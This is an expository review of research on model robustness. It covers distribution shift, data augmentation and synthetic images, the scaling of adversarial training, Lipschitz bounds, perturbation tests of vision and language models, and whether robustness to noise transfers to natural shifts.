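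Dünkel and colleagues found that in DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, the relative corruption error on their generated images fell from 0.747 for the small version to 0.582 for the huge one (AlexNet scores 1). But after they controlled for in-distribution accuracy, model size correlated negatively with accuracy under shift (partial correlation −0.358). They conclude that larger models do better under shift because they are more accurate in distribution, and that the extra parameters bring no further benefit.

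Their accuracy table fits this explanation less well. All five DeiT3 versions scored 91% or 92% on unshifted generated images, but accuracy at the strongest shift rose steadily with model size, from 77% to 81%. The unshifted images may be too easy to show how much better the larger models are. Five models are also too few to distinguish between the two explanations with much confidence.

The same study shows how much the training recipe matters. All the models below are vision transformers of the same "base" size.

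| Training | Images | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, standard recipe | ImageNet | 0.926 |
| Labels, standard recipe | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.722 |
| Labels, DeiT3 recipe | ImageNet | 0.610 |
| Pretraining without labels (MAE) | ImageNet | 0.732 |
| Pretraining without labels (MoCo v3) | ImageNet | 0.669 |
| Pretraining without labels (DINO) | ImageNet | 0.636 |

Pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21k lowered the error by 0.20. The DeiT3 training recipe lowered it by 0.32 without any new images. This reduction is also larger than the gap between a ResNet-152 (0.790) and VMamba (0.574), the best architecture Dünkel and colleagues compared. When two architectures are trained with different recipes, it is therefore easy to mistake the recipe's effect for the architecture's.

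### Augmentation and generated images as coverage

Unlike reweighting, data augmentation can add kinds of examples that the training data lacks, such as snowy images. A generator can also create new objects and scenes.

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined three ways to add variety. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, supplied a million synthetic images. TrivialAugment applied a randomly chosen standard change, such as a rotation. Style transfer gave some of the real and synthetic images the colours and textures of a painting. It does this inside a pretrained network, where it replaces the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the photograph $c$ with those in the painting $s$:

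$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the photograph, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 in the painting, a value of 3 becomes 8. A second network turns the new values back into a picture. The object mostly keeps its outline, but its texture no longer predicts its class.

The table shows accuracy on clean and corrupted images for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and for TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

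| Added to ordinary training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4% | 48.8% | 62.0% | 24.6% |
| Synthetic images | 80.3% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 33.7% |
| Style transfer | 78.9% | 62.3% | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9% | 65.9% | 68.0% | 39.4% |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.1% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 44.4% |
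| All three | 82.4% | 71.6% | 73.1% | 48.0% |

On CIFAR-100, altering the images helped far more than generating new ones. Adding synthetic images to the other two methods gained only 1.5 points on corrupted images. Synthetic images helped more on TinyImageNet, but the generator there had been trained on the full ImageNet, so part of that gain came from information in real photographs outside the small training set.

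The synthetic images did not have to look realistic to be useful for training. Applying style transfer to all the synthetic CIFAR-10 images raised their FID, a standard measure of distance from real images, from 2.5 to 52. On CIFAR-100, training still worked best with 40 to 50% of the synthetic images restyled.

TrivialAugment includes changes in brightness and contrast, which are also among the test corruptions, so some of the gain could come from training on near-copies of the test. Mintun and colleagues chose corruptions that look different from the 15 standard ones. On these, the full method raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 46.7% to 61.6%. This gain of 15 points is smaller than the 23 points on the standard corruptions, but it is too large to come only from near-copies.

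Overlap between the training data and the test explains more of another result. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and their own generated images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while clean accuracy fell by 2 points. They had taken most of the styles for their generated images, such as cartoons, sculptures and tattoos, from ImageNet-R.

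### Robustness that early layers lose

Networks trained on the same data can also differ in robustness depending on when their layers stop learning. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal features of a ResNet-18 during training. In the first layers, features of clean and corrupted copies of an image were most alike early on, then grew less similar. A likely reason is that networks tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones, and noise and blur mostly damage the fine ones.

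Similar features alone are weak evidence, because a layer that ignored its input would produce identical features for every image. Intervening on the early layers gives stronger evidence. Freezing the first layers of a ResNet-50 early in training, while the rest continued to learn, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting those layers to an earlier state partway through training, then updating them slowly, raised it to 43.1%. In the same comparison, VOneNet scored 40.3% and a network with Gabor filters scored 37.5%, so weights from early in training did better than hand-designed filters. But the larger gain, 3.9 points, is less than half of what Benz and colleagues got by recomputing the batch statistics on corrupted images.

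### The price of adversarial robustness

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. A network can learn to resist attacks on its training images and still fail under the same attacks on new ones. According to Siedel and colleagues, all the top entries for adversarial robustness on the RobustBench leaderboard use generated images.

Improving robustness on CIFAR-10 has taken much larger networks and far more training data. The network that Madry and colleagues trained in 2017 had a robust accuracy of about 44% under AutoAttack, with changes to each pixel value limited to 8/255. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% with a much larger network and 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. This is still well below the accuracy of ordinary networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, nearly all of which they classify correctly.

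Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from model size, the number of images and the quality of the generated images. The curves level off near 90%. As Zimmerli and colleagues note, part of the remaining error comes from altered images that also fool people. Some attacks within the limit change a 32 × 32 image so much that its original label is no longer clearly right. The plateau would then be partly due to a flaw in the test. The 90% figure is also an extrapolation far beyond the networks anyone has trained, so it is much less certain than the 74%.

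Later in 2024, Amini and colleagues raised the best CIFAR-10 result from 73.7% to 75.3% with MeanSparse, a change to the network's layers. It replaces feature values close to a channel's average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attack could use. It also makes the gradient zero for those values, so gradient masking is a concern when testing it. Even if the 1.6-point gain is real, it is small compared with the gains from larger networks, more data and better training over the preceding years.

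More data and larger models have helped on ImageNet too. Wang and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a large vision transformer on a web-scale collection of images. The model reached a robust accuracy of about 71% under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Both the model and the dataset were unusually large, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

Generated data also helps certified networks, though less so far. Altstidl and colleagues (2023) added images from a diffusion model and improved the best guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.95 points for L2 changes of up to 36/255 and 1.39 points for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The gain was larger for networks whose training accuracy was well above their test accuracy. This makes sense because new images mainly help a network that has begun to memorise the old ones, and a network whose Lipschitz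 limit already prevents it from fitting its training images has less to gain. The same reasoning may explain why enlarging LipNeXt fourfold lowered its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, where images are scarce, but raised it on part of ImageNet.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Brau and colleagues point out that every feedforward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on this constant. A model with roughly as many parameters as training examples can usually fit all the labels, but their theorem shows that fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant takes many more parameters.

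Let there be $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, and a model $f$ with $p$ parameters. Suppose the labels contain noise, and the model's squared error on the training set is lower than the noise level by $\epsilon$, which means it has partly memorised the noise. Then with high probability, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of a few such distributions. In a distribution with this property, such as high-dimensional Gaussian noise, any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Second, the labels contain noise that cannot be predicted from the inputs. Third, the parameters are of moderate size, and a small change to them changes the outputs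 only slightly.

The proof counts functions. On isoperimetric inputs scaled to a typical length of 1, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ varies by only about $L/\sqrt{d}$ around its average. If someone picks one such function before seeing the data, the probability that it matches the noise in $n$ labels by an amount $\epsilon$ is at most about

$$e^{-nd\epsilon^2/L^2}$$

A model with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of matching the noise, $p$ must be at least about $nd\epsilon^2/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the theorem.

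CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. For a network with $p = 1.5$ million parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 10. For constant $\epsilon$, a network of that size that fits noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of order 10. Lowering it to order 1 would take about 150 million parameters.

These numbers are rough. They use the theorem's scaling, in which an image has a length of about 1, whereas a CIFAR-10 image of medium brightness has a length of about 28 in the usual units, so they cannot be compared directly with the constants of 1-Lipschitz networks. Real images also vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing $d$ with a smaller effective dimension for such data. CIFAR-10 labels contain little noise, which makes $\epsilon$ small and the limit weaker.

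The theorem also gives a number of parameters that is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient. A network with that many parameters can still be very sensitive, and ordinary training does little to prevent this. A small network can avoid the limit by not fitting the noise. 1-Lipschitz networks may do this, since they often misclassify many training images.

### Large vision models under ordinary edits

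*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well large pretrained encoders cope with common changes to photographs, such as editing, compression and blurring. Although the study appeared in April 2026, it tested four versions of CLIP, from 2021, and two of DINOv2, from 2023. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for the two models that Liu and colleagues used as classifiers, averaged over the range of strengths for each change.

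| Change to the image | CLIP ViT-L/14, no labelled training images | DINOv2 ViT-g/14, with a trained linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Across all nine changes tested, CLIP lost an average of 4.5 points of accuracy and DINOv2 lost 1.9. But DINOv2 made fewer mistakes on unaltered images, and relative to that baseline, each model made about 14% more mistakes. On Food101, a dataset of photographs of dishes, mistakes increased by 77% for CLIP and 82% for DINOv2. DINOv2's smaller losses in points are therefore mostly what one would expect from its higher accuracy on unaltered images. The two models also differ in size, training and the kind of classifier on top, so the table cannot isolate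 the effect of any of these.

Liu and colleagues describe the encoders as generally non-robust. That seems too strong for ImageNet, where the larger model lost less than 5 points under every change. The losses on Food101 were more serious, reaching 12.7 points for CLIP and 9.1 for DINOv2, both under frost.

They also measured how far each change moves an image's embedding, the list of numbers that an encoder outputs. They scaled every embedding to length 1, then found the smallest ball containing the embeddings of several altered copies of the image. The ball's radius is 0 if the encoder ignores the change. Two embeddings 60 degrees apart are a distance of 1 from each other, so a ball around just those two has a radius of 0.5. Within each model, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew, so the radius can predict which images are at risk of being misclassified, without labels.

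The effect of size depended on the model family. The larger CLIP models had larger radii than the smaller ones in almost every test, while the larger DINOv2 model had smaller radii than the smaller one. Among CLIP models of similar size, vision transformers moved less than ResNets. As with score margins, comparisons between models need caution, because a movement of 0.1 matters less if a model places its classes far apart, and the radius doesn't measure that distance.

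### Language models under typos, rewording and distractors

A small change to a text is harder to define than a small change to an image, because replacing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning while rewriting every word may preserve it. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, survey the changes that make models fail, including typos, paraphrases, irrelevant sentences and reordered multiple-choice answers. They trace many of the failures to shortcuts. For example, a model that judges whether two sentences contradict each other may learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "no" or "never".

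Published scores show how large the effects have been, but only for particular models at a particular time. In October 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, and found differences of up to 76 accuracy points for LLaMA-2-13B. In 2024, Gan and colleagues searched for the most damaging typos in school mathematics problems. Changing one character lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 43.7% to 38.6%, and changing eight lowered it to 19.2%. Accidental typos would do less damage.

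Distractors also affected stronger models. In October 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant but relevant-sounding clauses to mathematics problems. When a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, some models subtracted those five. Accuracy dropped by up to 65%. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, lost about 17 points. In March 2025 Rajeev and colleagues reported that adding an unrelated remark about cats' sleeping habits more than doubled a model's chance of getting a problem wrong.

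These tests are good evidence that a model can score high on standard problems and still fail in this way, and they suggest what to test in a new model. None of them included the frontier models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how often current models fail.

Some researchers try to predict the failures instead. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, gave a language model questions such as whether an item costs between two stated amounts. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered its accuracy, although the arithmetic was the same. Using questions the model answered correctly, they located the internal values that represent the steps of the calculation. To check the answer to a new question, they copy these values from the new question into the model while it processes familiar questions.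 If the copied values still lead to the same answer, the model probably calculated it in the usual way, and the answer is more likely to be right.

Across five tasks, this method improved the average AUC-ROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, by 13.84% over earlier methods. It requires researchers to already know how the model solves the task, which they rarely do for open-ended questions.

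### How quickly a failure can become outdated

Scores on unfamiliar tasks can change quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, in which a system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), as revised in April, reports a score of 0.50% for the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. By then, it would have been badly wrong to cite the March result as a limit of current AI.

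The score of 62.7% doesn't show what caused the improvement, because the three results come from models that differ in data, size and training methods. The software around the model also affects the score. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation ran it with OpenAI's context-management features. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure and does not claim that the model has general intelligence.

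The benchmark also puts the system in new environments but, unlike most of the tests above, doesn't measure how a small change to the same environment affects performance or search for the most damaging change. A model could do well on ARC-AGI-3 and still misread a photograph with a few carefully chosen pixel changes.

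## Whether robustness to noise carries over to distribution shift

Attacks and certificates concern altered copies of a single image, but most developers also want a network that works on images from a new source. Layers that limit the effect of small changes would provide this too if the following argument were sound:

1. A shift in the conditions of use amounts to a limited change to each input.
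2. Suitable layers limit how far the scores move in response to such a change.
3. If the scores move little enough, correct answers stay correct.

All three statements hold for a change smaller than an image's certified radius. A new camera or a new country is a harder test.

### A bound based on how far images move

Photographing every training object again under the new conditions would give each old image $x$ a counterpart $x'$ with the same label. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the input, the losses on the two images differ by at most $L\,\|x'-x\|_2$, so the expected loss changes by at most the average of this bound over all pairs.

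The pairs don't have to show the same object. Any way of pairing the old distribution $P$ with the new distribution $Q$ gives a valid limit, as long as both images in a pair have the same label. The smallest average distance that a pairing can achieve is the Wasserstein distance:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\big| \le L\,W(P,Q), \qquad W(P,Q)=\min_{\text{pairings}} \mathbb{E}\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

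The usual definition of $W$ allows every pairing, so the bound also assumes that the optimal pairing never matches images with different labels, such as a cat and a dog. Unlike importance weighting, the bound does not require the training and test distributions to overlap. For example, $W$ is still small if a new lens makes every image slightly darker than any training image.

Suppose there are only two photographs, a stop sign by day and the same sign at night, and the L2 distance between them is 100. The day photograph makes up 90% of the training data but only half of the images the network sees in use. The pairing with the smallest average distance leaves 60% of the images unchanged and moves the other 40% from day to night, so $W = 0.4 \times 100 = 40$. With $L = 1$, the expected loss can rise by at most 40. If the network's loss is 0.1 by day and 2 at night, the expected loss rises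 from 0.29 to 1.05, so the bound is correct but about fifty times larger than the actual rise of 0.76.

Accuracy has no Lipschitz constant, because a tiny change to an image can change the network's answer, but robustness certificates give a similar guarantee. For any radius $R$, accuracy on the new images is at least the certified robust accuracy at $R$ minus the share of images that the shift moves by $R$ or more. In the example, that share is 40% for any radius up to 100.

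### How far a new scanner moves an image

If a new scanner brightens every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, the image moves by 0.05 × √(224 × 224 × 3) ≈ 19 in L2 distance. Replacing a background that fills half the image, with a typical difference of 0.3 per value, moves it by about 82. Both distances far exceed 1, the larger of the two certified radii for LipNeXt.

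The Wasserstein bound is no more useful here. The softmax loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{2}$ in the scores, so for a 1-Lipschitz network the bound on the increase in expected loss from the brighter scans is 27. That is far more than 6.9, the loss of a network that gives a thousand classes equal probability.

Some shifts don't fit the first premise. Under concept shift, such as a stricter definition of a disease, $W$ can be zero even though some old answers are now wrong. Under label shift, no pairing can match every image with one that has the same label.

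These calculations show that the guarantee fails for ordinary shifts, but the network may still perform well on them. The bound must hold for the worst direction of change, while a network may barely respond to a uniform brightening. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether robustness to noise helps in practice.

### A comparison of 204 models

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Eighty-six of the models used a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation or Zhang's blur filters. The team measured the models' effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts, on several sets of unmodified photographs. They then correlated effective robustness with robustness to synthetic corruptions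 and to attacks.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, YouTube | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The correlations for ImageNetV2 are low partly because there is little gain to predict. Among the more accurate models, the largest gain that Taori and colleagues list is 2.1 points above the line. The correlations for ObjectNet are zero or negative, and no similar explanation is obvious.

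On video frames from YouTube, a ResNet-50 trained on images with Gaussian noise was 4.0 percentage points more accurate than a standard ResNet-50, and one trained on JPEG-compressed images was 6.3 points more accurate. Both kinds of training may have helped because online video is compressed and often noisy. Neither consistently improved accuracy across the other natural shifts.

Another test by the same team comes closer to the first premise. It takes a video frame and up to 20 similar-looking neighbours, and counts the network as correct only if it classifies all of them correctly. The differences between frames arise naturally but are small to the eye. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on one such dataset and 3.9 on the other, but their accuracy on the worst frame was respectively 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than that of the ordinary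 ResNet-50. They lost less accuracy between neighbouring frames, but their starting accuracy was so much lower that a user would have been better off with the ordinary network.

### Drawings, blur and French shopfronts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the claim that synthetic robustness does not transfer. They collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken, and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They also tested methods on the renditions in ImageNet-R and on a new dataset of shopfronts from Google StreetView. The shopfront classifier learned to recognise 20 types of business from North American images, and one of its test sets came from France. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50.

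| Added to training | ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |

DeepAugment, which distorts images by perturbing the internals of an image-processing network, lowered the error on renditions by 6 points. With AugMix added, the reduction was almost 11 points, to 53.2%, and clean error was nearly unchanged. This is a clear case of transfer from synthetic changes to a natural shift. But training with plain noise, the kind of change that most filters and noise layers target, lowered the error by less than 2 points.

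No method helped much in France, where the error about doubled with all of them, and DeepAugment and style transfer made it slightly worse. Changing only the camera, to an older StreetView model, raised the ordinary network's error from 27.2% to 28.6%. A change of camera alone can therefore be a mild shift, but in the blood-cell datasets the laboratory and staining changed along with the scanner.

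The two teams agree more about the facts than their conclusions suggest. In a later analysis of ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Robustness seems to transfer when the natural shift resembles the synthetic change, as real blur resembles simulated blur and a cartoon resembles a photograph with distorted texture. But French shopfronts have different architecture and design, which changes to local texture do not imitate.

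Among models trained without extra data, the one with the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R, 22.7 points, combined adversarial training with layers that denoise the feature maps. It was also 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than its baseline. This comparison does not separate the effect of the layers from that of the adversarial training. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had a higher error on the renditions than a standard ResNet-50, 68.6% compared with 63.9%.

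### Gains on noise and losses in fog

Even among synthetic corruptions, making a network less sensitive to one kind can make it more sensitive to another. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained this with the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Natural photographs have most of their power in coarse patterns, so Gaussian noise, which is equally strong at every scale, dominates the fine ones. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the coarse patterns.

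The team compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with one trained on noisy images and two that had a fixed filter in front. One used a low-pass filter, which removes fine patterns, and the other used a high-pass filter, which removes the coarsest ones. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, with results for the corruptions averaged over severity levels.

| Test images | Ordinary | Trained with noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
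|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Low contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 52.4% | 47.9% |

The low-pass filter is the kind of layer the second premise requires. It gained 4 points under Gaussian noise and lost 17 in fog. The high-pass filter had the opposite effect, which is good evidence that the choice of scale causes the trade-off. A network that cannot use fine patterns has to rely more on coarse ones, which fog damages.

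Fine patterns also contain a lot of information about the label. Yin and colleagues trained and tested a network on images with only the finest patterns left, which a person can hardly see. The network still classified more than half of them correctly. This helps explain the 5-point loss in clean accuracy.

The trade-off does not hold for all filters. Zhang's blur filters, which act only where a feature map shrinks, raised clean accuracy, and the filtered network of Vasconcelos and colleagues improved most in fog. Varied augmentation also largely avoids the trade-off. A ResNet-50 trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image changes, did better than the ordinary network in noise (58.0%), fog (65.3%) and low contrast (56.6%), even with brightness and contrast changes removed from the mixture.

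Scale doesn't explain everything, though. On CIFAR-10, the team trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average power at every scale. The network became more robust to coarse perturbations, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine patterns much more easily than coarse ones, which make up most of the image. Another likely reason is that fog washes out the whole image consistently, while noise has random signs. If so, matching a disturbance's power is not enough to imitate it.

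### Attacks and new domains measured together

Recent studies have measured robustness to attacks and to new domains together. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers with seven methods, producing 231 models, and tested them repeatedly during training. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 1/255 peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. Accuracy on new domains, such as sketches for a model fine-tuned on photographs, rose with clean accuracy and then levelled off.

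Updating all the parameters gave the highest accuracy on new domains, about 73%, compared with 61% for training only the last layer. But it gave a below-average trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on all five datasets used for the attack tests. Li and colleagues infer that different mechanisms drive the two kinds of robustness. The inference is plausible but indirect, because they ran the domain tests on a sixth dataset, so no model has both scores. The models also had no defence against attacks.

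Across the 118 models that Hoak and colleagues attacked, a model's average result on a group of tests that includes distorted and out-of-distribution images explained at most 27% of the variation in accuracy under attack. The relation was not statistically significant for the largest attack, of size 1/255.

Adversarial training can strengthen a model's reliance on a shortcut. Moayeri and colleagues described this trade-off between robustness to perturbations and robustness to distribution shift in 2022, and Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when it occurs for linear classifiers. Their data has a core feature that always reflects the label and a spurious feature that matches it with probability $\zeta$. Each feature forms two Gaussian clusters and is easier to use when they are further apart. They fit a classifier,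 perturb the training data against it, fit a second classifier to the perturbed data, and test both on data where the spurious feature does not help predict the label.

In the cows and camels example, suppose shape has a mean of ±1 and background a mean of ±2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.5 moves both features towards the wrong class. On images where the background matches the animal, shape keeps half of its signal and background keeps three quarters, so the second classifier relies more on the background. If the means were swapped, it would rely more on shape.

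This matches what Wang and colleagues found for strongly biased data. With moderate bias, L-infinity perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature over a wide range of settings, while L2 perturbations mostly did not. All their experiments used synthetic data with two features. Nobody knows how to measure which feature is easier to separate in photographs. But grass and sand differ in colour over a large area, so the background is a good candidate for the feature that survives a small perturbation.

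### Networks that ignore too much

The third premise holds only if the right answer stays the same when the input changes. A network can also fail by keeping its answer when the label has changed, which researchers call excessive invariance. Yin and colleagues cite an example by Jacobsen and colleagues, a version of MNIST in which the position of one added pixel identifies the digit. A network that uses only this pixel classifies such images perfectly, but its answer would stay the same if someone redrew a 3 as an 8 and left the pixel in place. It also fails on images without the pixel.

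Measuring changes with a norm makes the problem worse for scans. Suppose a small tumour darkens a patch of 10 × 10 pixels by 0.1. This changes 300 values, so the L2 distance from the healthy scan is $0.1 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 1.7$. The brighter scanner moved the same image by 19. A network that kept its answer for every change of up to 19, to cope with the scanner, would give the scan with the tumour the same answer as the healthy one. A larger certified radius is therefore not always better, and improving Lipschitz layers cannot remove this conflict, because it comes from measuring both changes with the same norm.

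The usual reply is that a network should be insensitive to spurious influences but sensitive to the ones that determine the label, which Binkyte and colleagues call selective invariance. A layer can sometimes achieve this. For example, a layer that subtracts each image's average brightness completely removes the scanner's effect but leaves the tumour visible, because the tumour shifts that average by only 0.0002.

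A layer that subtracts the average value can correct for a new scanner that brightens every value equally, but someone has to know that the scanner does this. Limiting the network's response to all small changes requires no knowledge of scanners or tumours. If the scanner also changes the contrast in dark regions, where tumours appear, subtracting the average is not enough. The developer then needs images from the new scanner, or from enough different scanners for the network to learn which differences don't affect the diagnosis.
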